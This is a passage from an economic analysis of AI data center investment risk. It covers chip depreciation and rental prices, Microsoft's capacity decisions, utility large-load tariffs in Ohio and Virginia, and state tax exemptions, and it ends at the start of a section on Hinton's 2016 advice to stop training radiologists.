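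The argument is weaker if the payments come early. If $2 trillion of contracts fell due within four years, they would cost $500 billion a year before rent, which is more than the companies' capital spending in 2025. The argument also does not apply to Oracle, the smaller cloud companies or the developers, whose other income is small relative to what they have promised to pay.

The shortage of computing is another reason for calm. Anthropic had to pay a premium for extra computing in 2026, and a landlord who loses a tenant during a shortage can find another. This protects the first data centers to open better than later ones, as railway investors discovered in the 1840s. A lease signed today for a building that opens in 2029 depends on conditions then, and the current shortage is one reason companies are signing so many of these leases.

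### What accounts leave out

The totals count some of the same money more than once. Suppose Anthropic promises Amazon $10 billion for computing, and to provide it Amazon promises $3 billion to a landlord and $6 billion to a chip maker. These promises add up to $19 billion, but Anthropic's customers need to supply only $10 billion for everyone to be paid. If Anthropic fails, Amazon still owes $9 billion. Including Anthropic in the ECB's sample raises the ECB's total, but doesn't necessarily increase the system's eventual loss by the same amount.

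Accounts also show little about the terms that would matter most in a slump. The published totals don't show how much of the $2 trillion has an exit fee, which guarantees have caps, or which suppliers would rather renegotiate than sue their biggest customer. OpenAI's revisions suggest that suppliers sometimes renegotiate. Washington's abandoned reactors show that even a contract that looks unconditional can fail in court.

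The largest gap in the information is about private lenders. Bonds trade daily, so investors can watch Meta's credit weaken or improve. Private loans rarely change hands, and the funds that hold them mostly estimate their value themselves. Barr warned that this kind of opacity can worsen a sell-off, because investors who can't tell where the losses are may sell everything that might contain them. A life insurer that owns part of a loan to a data center developer may not learn that the site has lost its tenant until the developer misses a payment.

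## What chip prices show about obsolescence and shortage

Chips and other computing equipment make up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data center, and nobody knows how long they will earn money. Nvidia, the main supplier, releases a better chip about once a year, so older ones should lose value quickly. But when customers want more computing than companies have built, they pay high prices to rent old chips too. Hourly rents for old chips are the best available evidence of which effect is stronger. Falling rents suggest obsolescence, and rising rents suggest that the industry has built too little.

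### How long a chip lasts

A chip's *physical life* ends when it breaks. Its *useful life* ends when it no longer earns enough to be worth running, which may be much sooner. Its *accounting life* is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost in the accounts, and is supposed to estimate its useful life.

Chips can physically last for many years, but they can stop being worth running much sooner. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay keeps its chips busy 85% to 94% of the time for five to six years, then uses them more lightly for several more. DSHR's Blog's *Depreciation* (2025) cites an estimate that Bitcoin mining machines were worth running for only about 16 months, although the miners assumed five years in their accounts. Mining is an extreme case because the network pays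 out the same number of coins however many machines compete for them, so a new machine takes income from the old ones. New AI chips may serve new customers instead.

Reported profit depends heavily on how many years a company assumes its chips will last. A company that buys $30 billion of chips deducts $5 billion a year from its profit if it assumes six years, and $10 billion if it assumes three. If it assumes six and the chips are worthless after three, it will have overstated its profit by $15 billion over those three years and must then write off that amount at once. Under either assumption, the company spends the full $30 billion in cash when it buys the chips.

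According to the National Law Review, the big technology companies repeatedly lengthened these depreciation lives between 2020 and 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon moved from three years to four in January 2020. The companies' filings show the lives they were using by 2025.

| Company | Accounting life of servers, end of 2021 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 years | 5 years for some, 6 for the rest |
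| Alphabet | 4 years | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 4 years | 6 years |
| Meta | About 4 years | 5.5 years |

In January 2025 Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, and expected this to lower its operating profit for the year by about $0.7 billion. In the same month Meta lengthened its estimate for its servers from five years to five and a half, which it expected to cut depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

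Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, called long accounting lives a common form of fraud. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He assumed that chips are worth keeping for only two to three years. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate them over four to six years because they have seen chips last that long.

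If Burry is right about how long servers last, his total is now much too small. Suppose $450 billion of the $755 billion that the five largest companies were forecast to spend in 2026 goes on servers. Depreciating that one year's purchases over six years instead of three lowers the expense by $75 billion a year, or $225 billion by the end of 2028.

Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* argues that Burry was wrong. It cites the analyst Azeem Azhar, who found that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than the $21 billion in depreciation that the industry recorded. But the $21 billion depends on the useful lives that companies assume in their accounts, which Burry disputes. If those lives were half as long, depreciation on mostly new equipment would be about $42 billion, well above revenue.

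### What chips rent for

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has the longest price record. Most large customers rent under private contracts that last at least six months, so advertised prices can mislead. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, surveyed more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year contracts. The firm also publishes an index that combines advertised prices with contract surveys, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, which gives it good information but also a stake in the market.

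Another firm, Silicon Data, tracks *on-demand* rents, which customers pay by the hour without a long contract. Its index covers *neoclouds*, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) and Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* quote its figures. For newer chips, the investor Tunguz (2026) reports an index from the marketplace Ornn, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives the median advertised price for each generation.

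| Chip | Kind of price | Dollars per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contracts, midpoint of survey range (SemiAnalysis) | 3.05 in early 2023, 2.00 in late 2024, 1.70 in October 2025, 2.35 in March 2026 |
| H100 | Advertised prices mixed with surveys (SemiAnalysis) | 6.62 in late 2023, 3.91 in late 2024, 2.84 in October 2025, 2.80 in March 2026 |
| H100 | On-demand at neoclouds (Crosley; Princeton CITP) | 3.06 in September 2024, 2.36 in June 2025, 2.10 in December 2025 |
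| B200, the H100's successor | Marketplace index (Tunguz) | 2.31 in early March 2026, 4.95 in late April |
| Chips released since 2024 | Advertised (Sarı) | 2.12 in October 2024, 5.45 in November 2026 |
| Chips released 2020 to 2023 | Advertised (Sarı) | 1.35 in October 2024, 1.60 in November 2026 |
| Older chips | Advertised (Sarı) | 1.77 in October 2024, 1.06 in November 2026 |

How far H100 rents appear to have fallen depends on the price series. In December 2025 Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy wrote that they had fallen 70% from a peak of over $8 an hour, and concluded that resale could not justify depreciating the chips over five or six years. But customers on one-year contracts had paid only about $3 an hour at the start, and their price had fallen 44%. Three months later the one-year price had risen 38% from its low, while the mixed index had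 hardly moved.

The medians for Sarı's newest group probably overstate the rise, because they cover whatever chips were on offer each month. Nvidia had barely begun shipping the B200 in October 2024, so the group then consisted largely of other chips.

### How much of the price is shortage

The prices of new chips provide a rough way to separate obsolescence from shortage. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a trend to data center chip prices and finds that the cost of a given amount of computing power falls about 30% a year. If H100 contracts had followed that trend from early 2023, the rent would have been about $1.10 an hour by March 2026, but it was $2.35. So more than half of that rent reflects something other than the cost of equivalent new computing, and the true share is probably higher because 2023 was also a year of shortage.

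SemiAnalysis attributes high H100 rents partly to AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own and have greatly increased customers' use of computing. It also cites higher hardware prices. Memory chips became several times more expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed new sites as a result. Customers who couldn't get new chips renewed their contracts for old ones, some at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. High H100 rents can therefore result from a shortage of memory as well as a shortage of data centers.

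Kshirsagar also argued that old chips would become uneconomic where electricity is scarce, because a new chip earns more from the same power. This had not happened by the spring of 2026. Nvidia rates an eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kilowatts for the H100 and 14.3 for the B200. SemiAnalysis's mixed prices were $2.80 an hour per chip for the H100 in March and $3.68 for the B200 in April. At those prices, the H100 server earned about $2.20 an hour per kilowatt and the B200 server $2.06, so owners short of power had no reason to replace working H100s.

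His claim that rents had fallen almost to running costs also looks wrong. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a cabinet of 72 newer chips costs about $0.2 million a year to run, or 32 cents per chip per hour. Even at $2.10 an hour, an H100 earned several times that amount.

Covering the purchase price is harder. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of that cabinet, with its share of the building, at $4.5 million. At the advertised prices they use, more than $10 per chip per hour, a fully rented cabinet pays for itself in under a year. At $3.68 it takes just over two years, or three if the rent also falls 30% a year. In that last case, years four to six would add about $1.1 million after running costs and before interest. So whether the owner makes a profit depends on the disputed years, even if the chips pay back their cost before Burry would scrap them.

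### What used chips sell for

Researchers have also estimated depreciation from second-hand prices. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracks two Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Launch price | Second-hand price, March 2026 | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, released 2018 | $10,000 | $60 | 99.4% |
| A100, released 2020 | $12,000 | $1,900 | 84.2% |

The A100 lost about 27% of its value a year on average, close to the 25% that Wachter and Wachter assume for equipment. The V100 lost almost half its value a year. In the fitted curves, chips lose value faster as they age, so a chip that has held its value for three years could still lose most of it in the next three.

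Blockworks, by contrast, reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value and the A100 most of its own. The gap is too wide to be noise. One possible reason is that the figures cover different goods, since the A100 also comes in a version with twice the memory, and a working server in a powered building is worth far more than a card sold on its own. A lender who takes chips as security needs to know exactly which price an appraiser used, as does a chip maker that has promised to make up a shortfall in their value.

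### Microsoft slows down, then runs short

In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of US data centers. A month later they said it had abandoned projects totaling about 2 GW in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. They said it had done so because it had more capacity than its demand forecast required and had decided to let others take some of OpenAI's new work. Google and Meta took over some of the sites. Microsoft said it might adjust its pace in places but would still spend about $80 billion that financial year.

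Microsoft's shortage of AI capacity lasted longer than it expected. In January 2025 Amy Hood, its finance chief, said it should roughly catch up by the end of June. In April she expected the shortage to last beyond June, in July until at least the end of the year, and in October until at least June 2026. Microsoft meanwhile rented capacity from neoclouds. In September it agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion, and in November it agreed to pay IREN $9.7 billion. Its leases on buildings not yet in use more than doubled in the nine months to March 2026.

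Prices gave Microsoft some reason for caution. One-year H100 contracts fell from about $2.35 an hour in the spring of 2024 to $1.95 in early 2025. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, unusually cheaply trained model in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Waiting also preserved the option to build for later chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he did not want to build gigawatts suited to only one generation of chips. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum 2026), a Goldman Sachs report, supports his concern, noting that some data centers designed less than two years earlier may lack the power and cooling for the next chips.

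Even so, slowing was probably a mistake given the evidence at the time. Microsoft's own customers were already waiting for capacity, which was a better sign of its demand than market rent. A site leased in early 2025 would also have opened in 2026 or 2027, so the early 2025 rent was the wrong price to use. But the mistake was manageable because Microsoft could rent from companies that had kept building, much as Anthropic bought computing at the last minute. The sites it gave up went to rivals instead of standing empty.

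Amazon did not slow down, but it was also short of capacity. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July 2026 that $220 billion of spending would still not provide enough, Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI*.

### Capacity that went unused

Some capacity stood idle during the shortage. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced companies had built many sites for training models, often in remote places with cheap power. National demand for AI was growing quickly, but it had shifted towards serving users, which works better from sites near them.

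Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said in November 2025 that the company had chips in storage that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. The chips were aging without bringing in any revenue.

Excess capacity can also be profitable when others have too little. In 2026 xAI, which had built Colossus 1 at record speed, rented the whole site to Anthropic along with part of a second one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year and the size of Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is at most $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, and probably well above the $2.35 of an ordinary contract even after a generous allowance for the second site.

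### Whether efficiency reduces the need for chips

Better software can cut the number of chips a service needs. At Microsoft, St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (*Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, 2026) found that sorting requests by length, so that short ones don't queue behind long ones, roughly halved the number of chips needed to serve the same traffic. They measured one peak hour in one region.

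As with better chips, total demand for chips may rise or fall depending on how customers respond to lower prices. If use grows by a larger factor than the price falls, the industry needs more chips than before. This is known as the *Jevons paradox*, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, in the short run, demand rises only slightly more than proportionally when prices fall, which leaves little room for the Jevons paradox. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) seems to find the opposite. It estimates that US spending on AI computing rose 145% in 2024 and 142% in 2025, while the effective price of AI output fell about 94%, or 16-fold, a year.

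The two results are compatible if price explains little of the growth. If use rises 1.1% for each 1% fall in price, a 16-fold fall in price raises use about 21-fold but spending by only a third. The rest of the 142% must have come from things like better models, new users and the computing that companies use for research, which Korinek and McKelvey assume is half of the total. They also hold the rent of each type of chip constant, so their spending figures leave out the swings in rents shown in the table. If cheaper AI drove the growth, planners could expect further efficiency gains to fill the new data centers, but if better models and new users drove it, demand could slow even as AI keeps getting cheaper.

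Customers have not always received the savings from more efficient use of chips. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that list prices for AI of a given quality fall about 40% a year, with a range from roughly 10% to 59%, but did not fall between January and July 2026. During a shortage, a company that halves the number of chips it needs can use the spare ones to serve waiting customers without cutting its price. In a market with idle chips, the same gain would leave more of them idle.

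Lee and Greenbaum estimate that AI investment will total $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031, assuming that people use more computing as it gets cheaper. The total is smaller if companies need a fixed amount of computing. Lee and Greenbaum consider the useful life of chips the most influential assumption, and they can't tell whether today's high rents for old chips reflect lasting value or only the present shortage.

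### The limits of today's prices

The chip rental market is patchy. Two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without knowing it, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. In mid-October 2026, one index of H100 transactions at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). The largest deals, which run for four or five years and fill whole sites, rarely appear in any index.

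Even an accurate current price would be a weak guide for a builder. A developer who decided to build because of the $3.05 price in early 2023 would have opened around 2025, when the same contract went for less than $2. Anyone who stopped building because of that lower price would have missed the rise in 2026. The exchange operator CME Group planned to start trading futures on H100 and B200 rents in October 2026, which would let a developer see and lock in a price for the months ahead. But the contracts track on-demand rents at neoclouds, and a large data center ordered now will mostly hold chips that Nvidia has not yet released.

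## What utility cases and local tax deals show about shifting the risk

A company that buys too many chips learns within a few years what the mistake cost, but the power lines that serve its data center can take forty years to pay off. If the data center closes early, the utility normally collects the remaining cost from its other customers. Many regulators now try to shift more of that risk to the data center's owner through *large-load tariffs*, special terms for very big customers that usually include a minimum bill and an exit fee. States and towns have taken on a different risk by giving up taxes in return for promised investment and jobs.

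### How a failed forecast reaches household bills

*Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy E3, explains how a utility recovers its costs. Each year the utility may collect its running costs, its taxes, part of what its equipment cost to build, and a profit on the building cost that customers have not yet repaid. The regulator divides this total among groups such as households, shops and factories. Dividing a group's share by the electricity it buys gives roughly the price per kilowatt-hour.

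Suppose a utility collects $1 billion a year by selling 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. It then builds lines, at a cost of $150 million a year, for a data center that plans to use another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the data center opens and everyone pays the same price, the price falls to about 9.6 cents. If it never opens, the price rises to 11.5 cents. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves about $42 in the first case and pays $150 more in the second.

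The second outcome can happen without anyone acting badly. Regulators usually let a utility recover spending from customers if it looked reasonable when it was made, which is why customers in Wisconsin are still paying for closed coal plants. Cooperatives are more exposed because their customers own them, so no outside shareholders can absorb part of a loss. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative expects data centers to account for more than 95% of its energy sales by 2032, according to Utility Dive.

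### One project, several requests

The phantom projects described earlier let a developer compare land, tax breaks and connection dates in several places before choosing a site. Each utility plans for the request it receives and reports it to the regional grid operator, so one data center can appear in the forecasts several times. The California State Assembly's *AI's Energy Impacts* (2026), a briefing for legislators, calls the demand that never arrives "ghost load". Klaus and MacCarthy reported an estimate by Astrid Atkinson, a former engineering director at Google, that utilities receive five to ten times as many connection requests as there are data centers being built.

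Discounting the requests does not solve the problem for an individual utility. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW site and applies to five utilities. If each counts a fifth of the request, or 100 MW, the regional total is correct. But one utility will end up 400 MW short, and the other four will each have planned for 100 MW too much.

A utility can instead require a financial commitment, since few developers would sign five long contracts if they planned to use only one. The commitment has to be large to deter them. Illinois requires a $1 million deposit, which is only about 0.01% of the cost of the 200 MW campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes.

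### What happened in Ohio

AEP Ohio, an American Electric Power (AEP) utility, stopped accepting new data centers around Columbus in 2023 because its lines there were running out of capacity. In July 2025 PUCO (2025), the state's utility regulator, approved a tariff for new data centers and told the company to lift the moratorium. Large customers would have to pay for up to 85% of the capacity they contracted for, for up to 12 years, even if they didn't use it.

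| When | What AEP Ohio or its parent counted | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Inquiries and early requests, from over 50 customers | More than 30 GW |
| September 2025 | Requests with a paid study, at 36 sites | 13.0 GW |
| February 2026 | Contracts signed under the new tariff | 5.6 GW |

AEP Ohio has confirmed the lower figures. It told customers in a November letter that it had received study requests for 13,022.7 MW (AEP Ohio, 2025), and it told the regulator in February that developers had signed contracts for 5,642 MW. Zach Miller, who manages data center connections at AEP Ohio, credited the tariff with separating real projects from "tire kickers" (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*).

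The tariff probably explains less of the fall than those figures suggest. An AEP Ohio executive testified in the tariff case that the 30 GW consisted of "inquiries and preliminary requests" (quoted in Power Magazine). Under the new process, a developer had to own, lease or hold an option on a site before asking for a study. AEP had already applied this test in October 2024, nine months before the tariff, and found that developers controlled land for only 11.2 GW (32%) of a 35 GW queue, according to its *2024 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2024). In AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), projects with paid studies made up 34% of a 38 GW queue. Requiring proof of land might therefore have caused most of the first drop without any minimum bill.

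The second drop, from 13.0 GW to 5.6 GW, came after developers had seen the contracts. But they had also just learned from the November letter that none of them could have power before about the end of 2031, and some would have to wait until 2033 or later. The wait does not fully explain the drop, because developers signed for 49% of the capacity they had asked about in central Ohio, where nearly half of it had the later date, but only 25% elsewhere, where every project had the 2031 date.

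Some developers may also have gone elsewhere. According to Utility Dive, AEP's Texas utility reported 36 GW of large projects backed by signed letters, up from 13 GW the previous fall. Nationally, announcements of new data centers fell by half between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, while developers in Ohio were deciding whether to sign. AEP Ohio changed the rules for all new large data centers at once, so there is no comparison group to separate these effects.

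The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's supreme court, doubts that the fall means much. Evans reports in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* that the association's president said AEP had used the 30 GW figure in the media but never as a planning forecast. The forecast AEP sent to PJM, the regional grid operator, in September 2025 still showed that 22.3 GW of new load would eventually be added in AEP Ohio's territory, including 11.1 GW from the projects with paid studies.

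AEP got the 11.1 GW by multiplying 13.0 GW by 85%, the share that customers would have to pay for. A year earlier it had multiplied by 60%, the minimum at the time. With this method, raising the minimum bill from 60% to 85% increases the forecast for the same projects by more than 40%. But a data center could pay for 85% of its capacity while using only half of it. AEP Ohio has since said it will use the smaller signed total for planning, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks*.

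The utility had also signed contracts for 12.2 GW before the tariff took effect, and the new terms do not currently apply to them. These contracts make up 68% of its 17.9 GW of contracted data center load. That total is about twice the recent peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers, so the state still depends heavily on the forecast being right.

### What the tariff terms protect

E3 counts 25 utilities in 19 states with approved tariffs for data centers, 18 of them approved in 2024 and 2025. The Ohio terms below come from AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*. The Virginia terms apply from January 2027 to large customers of Dominion Energy, which serves most of the world's biggest data center cluster.

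| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum bill | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | 85% of contracted transmission and distribution, 60% of generation |
| Contract length | Up to 12 years, including up to four years of build-up | At least 14 years |
| Collateral, held in case the customer can't pay | Half of all minimum charges over the contract, unless the customer has strong credit and plenty of cash | Most of the first year's expected bill, or more if the customer has weak credit |
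| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges, after at least five years of full service | Minimum charges for the 14-year contract, due at once |

Under the published formula, Ohio's minimum rises with a data center's size, from 60% just above 25 MW to 85% at about 117 MW.

Suppose a utility spends $600 million to connect a data center and, ignoring profit, recovers the cost evenly over 40 years, at $15 million a year. A customer that pays 85% of this for 12 years and then leaves has paid $153 million. Unless somebody else takes over the connection, other customers pay the remaining $447 million.

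| What happens | Customer pays | Others may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays 85% for 12 years, then leaves | $153 million | $447 million |
| Same, but contracted capacity builds up over the first four years | $138 million | $462 million |
| Customer pays 85% for 12 years plus a three-year exit fee | $191 million | $409 million |
| Customer goes bankrupt on the first day, having posted half the minimum charges | $76.5 million | $523.5 million |
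| Customer pays 85% for 12 years, then the whole unpaid balance | $573 million | $27 million |

The exit fee in the third row leaves other customers better off than Ohio's does. In Ohio, a customer with a four-year build-up can leave after the ninth year by paying three more years of minimum charges. It then has paid for 12 years, the length of the contract, so the fee adds nothing to the $153 million. The fee stops the customer from leaving early without paying, but it does not cover the 28 years after the contract ends. A customer that does not give notice in time pays more, because after the 12 years it must give three years' notice before leaving.

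Only the terms in the last row come close to fully compensating other customers. Regulators could do this by setting the exit fee equal to the unrepaid cost, which is $420 million after 12 years. The fee would fall by $15 million a year, and the utility could refund some of it if a new customer took the connection. Developers would find this fee hard to finance, and lenders would have to plan for it on top of the exposures described earlier.

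The example also understates the cost to other customers because it ignores the utility's profit. With a hypothetical 7% return, the connection costs $57 million in its first year and still costs $44 million in its thirteenth, after the customer has left.

Ohio protects its customers better before a data center opens. A developer that cancels, or delays by more than a year, must reimburse the full cost of the local works built for it. But the projects in AEP Ohio's queue also need a new high-voltage line from Indiana, which the reimbursement agreement doesn't cover. If most of the developers who signed agreements withdrew, the region could be left with a line built mainly for them.

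### Whether data centers pay their way

Bertolacini and colleagues tested Dominion's tariff on one hypothetical 100 MW data center. They assumed that the grid had no spare capacity, so Dominion had to add power stations and transmission to serve it. Over the life of the equipment, in 2025 dollars, the data center would pay $836 million and cost $799 million to serve, a gain of $37 million for the system. The system would gain $166 million with cheaper power sources and lose $92 million with more expensive ones.

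They also tested what would happen if the data center never arrived. The system would lose $415 million under Dominion's previous terms but only $57 million under the new ones. Spread over all of Dominion's sales, the $57 million loss adds about $0.000042 per kilowatt-hour, or 4 cents a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

CloudHQ, a data center developer, funded the study and reviewed it before publication, although E3 says the conclusions are its own. The study also models the failure of only one invented site, which is a mild test. If a hundred such sites failed in the same slump, the loss would be about $5.7 billion and the home's extra cost about $4 a month. The result assumes that the customer can pay 14 years of minimum charges when it leaves. A developer that abandons a site because it has run out of money may leave only its collateral, making the loss much closer to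 the old one.

Other evidence suggests that data centers raise costs for other customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that utilities spent $4.3 billion in 2024 extending transmission lines to data centers, a cost that other customers usually share. PJM, a grid operator that serves about 67 million people, pays power station owners to be available in future years. According to the California briefing, PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14 billion bill for these payments in 2025–26 to data center growth.

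Both findings can be true, because a data center can pay its full share of the price while also raising that price for everyone else. Suppose existing customers need 100 GW of capacity at $30,000 per megawatt, or $3 billion a year. Data centers add 5 GW, and the tighter market pushes the price to $50,000. The data centers pay $250 million for their own capacity, but existing customers now pay $5 billion, which is $2 billion more. The extra money goes to the owners of power stations, most of which already existed. E3's study leaves out this effect on market prices, and a minimum bill for power lines doesn't prevent it. If some of the 5 GW is ghost load, customers may pay the higher price because of data centers that never open.

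Past prices may not be a good guide either. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024 growth in a state's electricity use tended to lower its average prices, because utilities spread the same fixed costs over more sales. Klaus and MacCarthy reply that utilities had spare capacity in those years. Ryan Hledik, who worked on the study, agreed that utilities are now reaching capacity limits and that the extra cost could raise other customers' rates.

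### The technology companies' pledge

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to build, bring or buy the generation they need, to pay for grid upgrades, and to pay special rates "whether they use the electricity or not". The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) describes this as a guarantee that data centers will not raise household electricity costs.

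Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, call the pledge important but argue that it protects nobody until states write it into rules. States, not the federal government, set retail electricity rates, and only a few have adopted even parts of the pledge. Georgia's legislature considered but did not pass a bill to keep other customers from paying data center costs. Texas made large customers pay upfront for their connections but rejected a separate tariff for them. Klaus and MacCarthy suggest that a national body write a model tariff for states to adapt. Four of the companies that signed the pledge donate to Brookings, which published the article, though its argument does not favor them.

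The companies' conduct in Ohio supports the case for enforcement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft backed a rival settlement in the tariff case. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for households, reports in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that Meta also opposed the adopted terms and that the rival plan would have shifted more costs onto household bills. The companies took these positions more than a year before the pledge and may have changed their minds. The pledge also leaves out the smaller cloud companies and the developers who build for others, whose promises to pay are the least certain.

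Voluntary payments have been small so far. *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) reports that five data center companies contributed $8.4 million towards the bills of AEP Ohio's customers, enough to help about 21,000 people, or about $400 each.

Ohio has since made part of what the pledge aimed for a requirement. Customers there can choose a power supplier, and AEP Ohio buys power at auction for those who don't. A large data center that suddenly returned to this default service could raise the price households pay for it. In August 2026, PUCO (2026) ordered data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning and told AEP Ohio to buy power for them separately, at the data centers' expense.

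### What states give up in tax

Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. The 200 MW campus would contain about $5.6 billion of computing equipment, so a 6% tax would bring in $336 million. The state gives up this money when the equipment arrives and again whenever the owner replaces the chips.

Data centers create few permanent jobs in return. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employed about 50 people full time, after as many as 1,500 had worked on its construction. Even if the campus employed 200 people permanently, a 6% exemption would cost about $1.7 million per job, not counting construction work or property taxes.

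Companies can usually meet such modest job targets. Virginia generally asks for 50 new jobs and $150 million of investment, which a large AI data center exceeds many times over. The larger risk for a state is that more data centers arrive than it expected, because most exemptions have no limit on their total cost. Texas's estimate of its exemption's 2025 cost rose from $130 million to $1 billion in under two years. Virginia's exemption cost about $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Pennsylvania expects to give up more than $517 million a year by 2030–31. Here, a forecast that is too low harms taxpayers, who must replace the lost revenue or do without the services it would have paid for.

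A *clawback* makes a company repay a tax break if it misses its promised jobs or investment, but it works badly if the company has run out of money. Wisconsin avoided this problem in its 2017 deal with the electronics maker Foxconn. The state offered about $2.85 billion in tax credits for a factory with up to 13,000 jobs but agreed to pay only as Foxconn hired and invested. Foxconn missed its early hiring targets and got nothing for those years, and in 2021 the two sides reduced the credits to at most $80 million for 1,454 jobs. Local governments were more exposed because they had already spent heavily on land, roads and water pipes. Microsoft later bought much of the site for data centers.

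States could treat sales tax similarly by collecting it first and refunding it while the data center operates. If Pennsylvania, whose rate is 6%, refunded $336 million evenly over 12 years, it would pay back $28 million a year. An owner that left after five years would have received $140 million, and the state would keep the remaining $196 million. Pennsylvania's governor has proposed a different condition, which would limit the exemption to data centers that meet state standards, one of which requires them to pay the full cost of new generation built to serve them.

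### The cost of being too careful

Refusing data centers can also raise household bills. In the earlier example, the household saves $42 a year if the data center opens and loses $150 if it doesn't, so approving the lines benefits the household on average only if the chance of opening is above 78%. With a minimum bill that covers 85% of the new cost, the household's loss falls to about $22 a year while the contract lasts, and the chance of opening only has to be above 35%. A utility with such a tariff can therefore accept some projects that it would otherwise be right to refuse.

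Requiring firm commitments can also delay construction. AEP Ohio cannot submit a new data center to PJM until its developer signs a contract, and PJM will not seek bids for the regional line that the later projects need until AEP Ohio submits those projects. But a developer has little reason to sign for power that may arrive in 2033 or later. In 2024 AEP included some unsigned projects in its forecast to break this "circular reference". That gets the lines started sooner but puts some demand that may never materialize back into the plan.

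The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, argues in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the minimum bill, long contract and exit penalties will drive investment to other states. AEP's growth in Texas is consistent with this, though Texas also has its own rules for large customers and may have had power available sooner. Developers have not abandoned Ohio. In April 2026 President Trump announced a 10 GW data center at Piketon, in southern Ohio (WYSU 2026). If built in full, it would use nearly twice as much power as all the contracts signed under the new tariff combined. Local opposition may be a larger obstacle than tariffs. By Klaus and MacCarthy's count, it blocked or delayed at least 48 US projects worth $156 billion in 2025.

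Building too few power stations can also keep PJM's capacity prices high, since the data centers that do get built will compete with households for the same supply. California is trying to avoid building either too much or too little. Utilities there reported data center requests that could add almost 10 GW to peak demand by 2045. In January 2026 state planners left these requests out of the forecast that determines how much power suppliers must secure, which avoided a cost of roughly $500 million for 2026–27. They still allowed the grid operator to use the requests when planning local transmission lines. Large electricity users warned that this would not be enough to serve their projects. If they are right, California may have to buy power late and at a high price, as it did in 2001. The state's energy commission plans to check during 2026 how many of the requested connections go ahead,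 and it may step in before the 2027 forecast if demand grows faster than expected.

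## What employment data and surveys show about staffing for forecast AI

Cutting staff or training places because AI is expected to do the work soon is also a commitment, because skills take years to build and people who leave an occupation seldom come back. Patients or customers wait longer if the forecast overestimates AI's abilities, while an underestimate leaves people who spent years learning a skill that employers no longer want.

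### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. According to Inside Story, he added that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

The economist Joshua Gans was there and recalls that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on AI, but the advice also depended on how many scans doctors would order, who would pay for them and what other work radiologists do.

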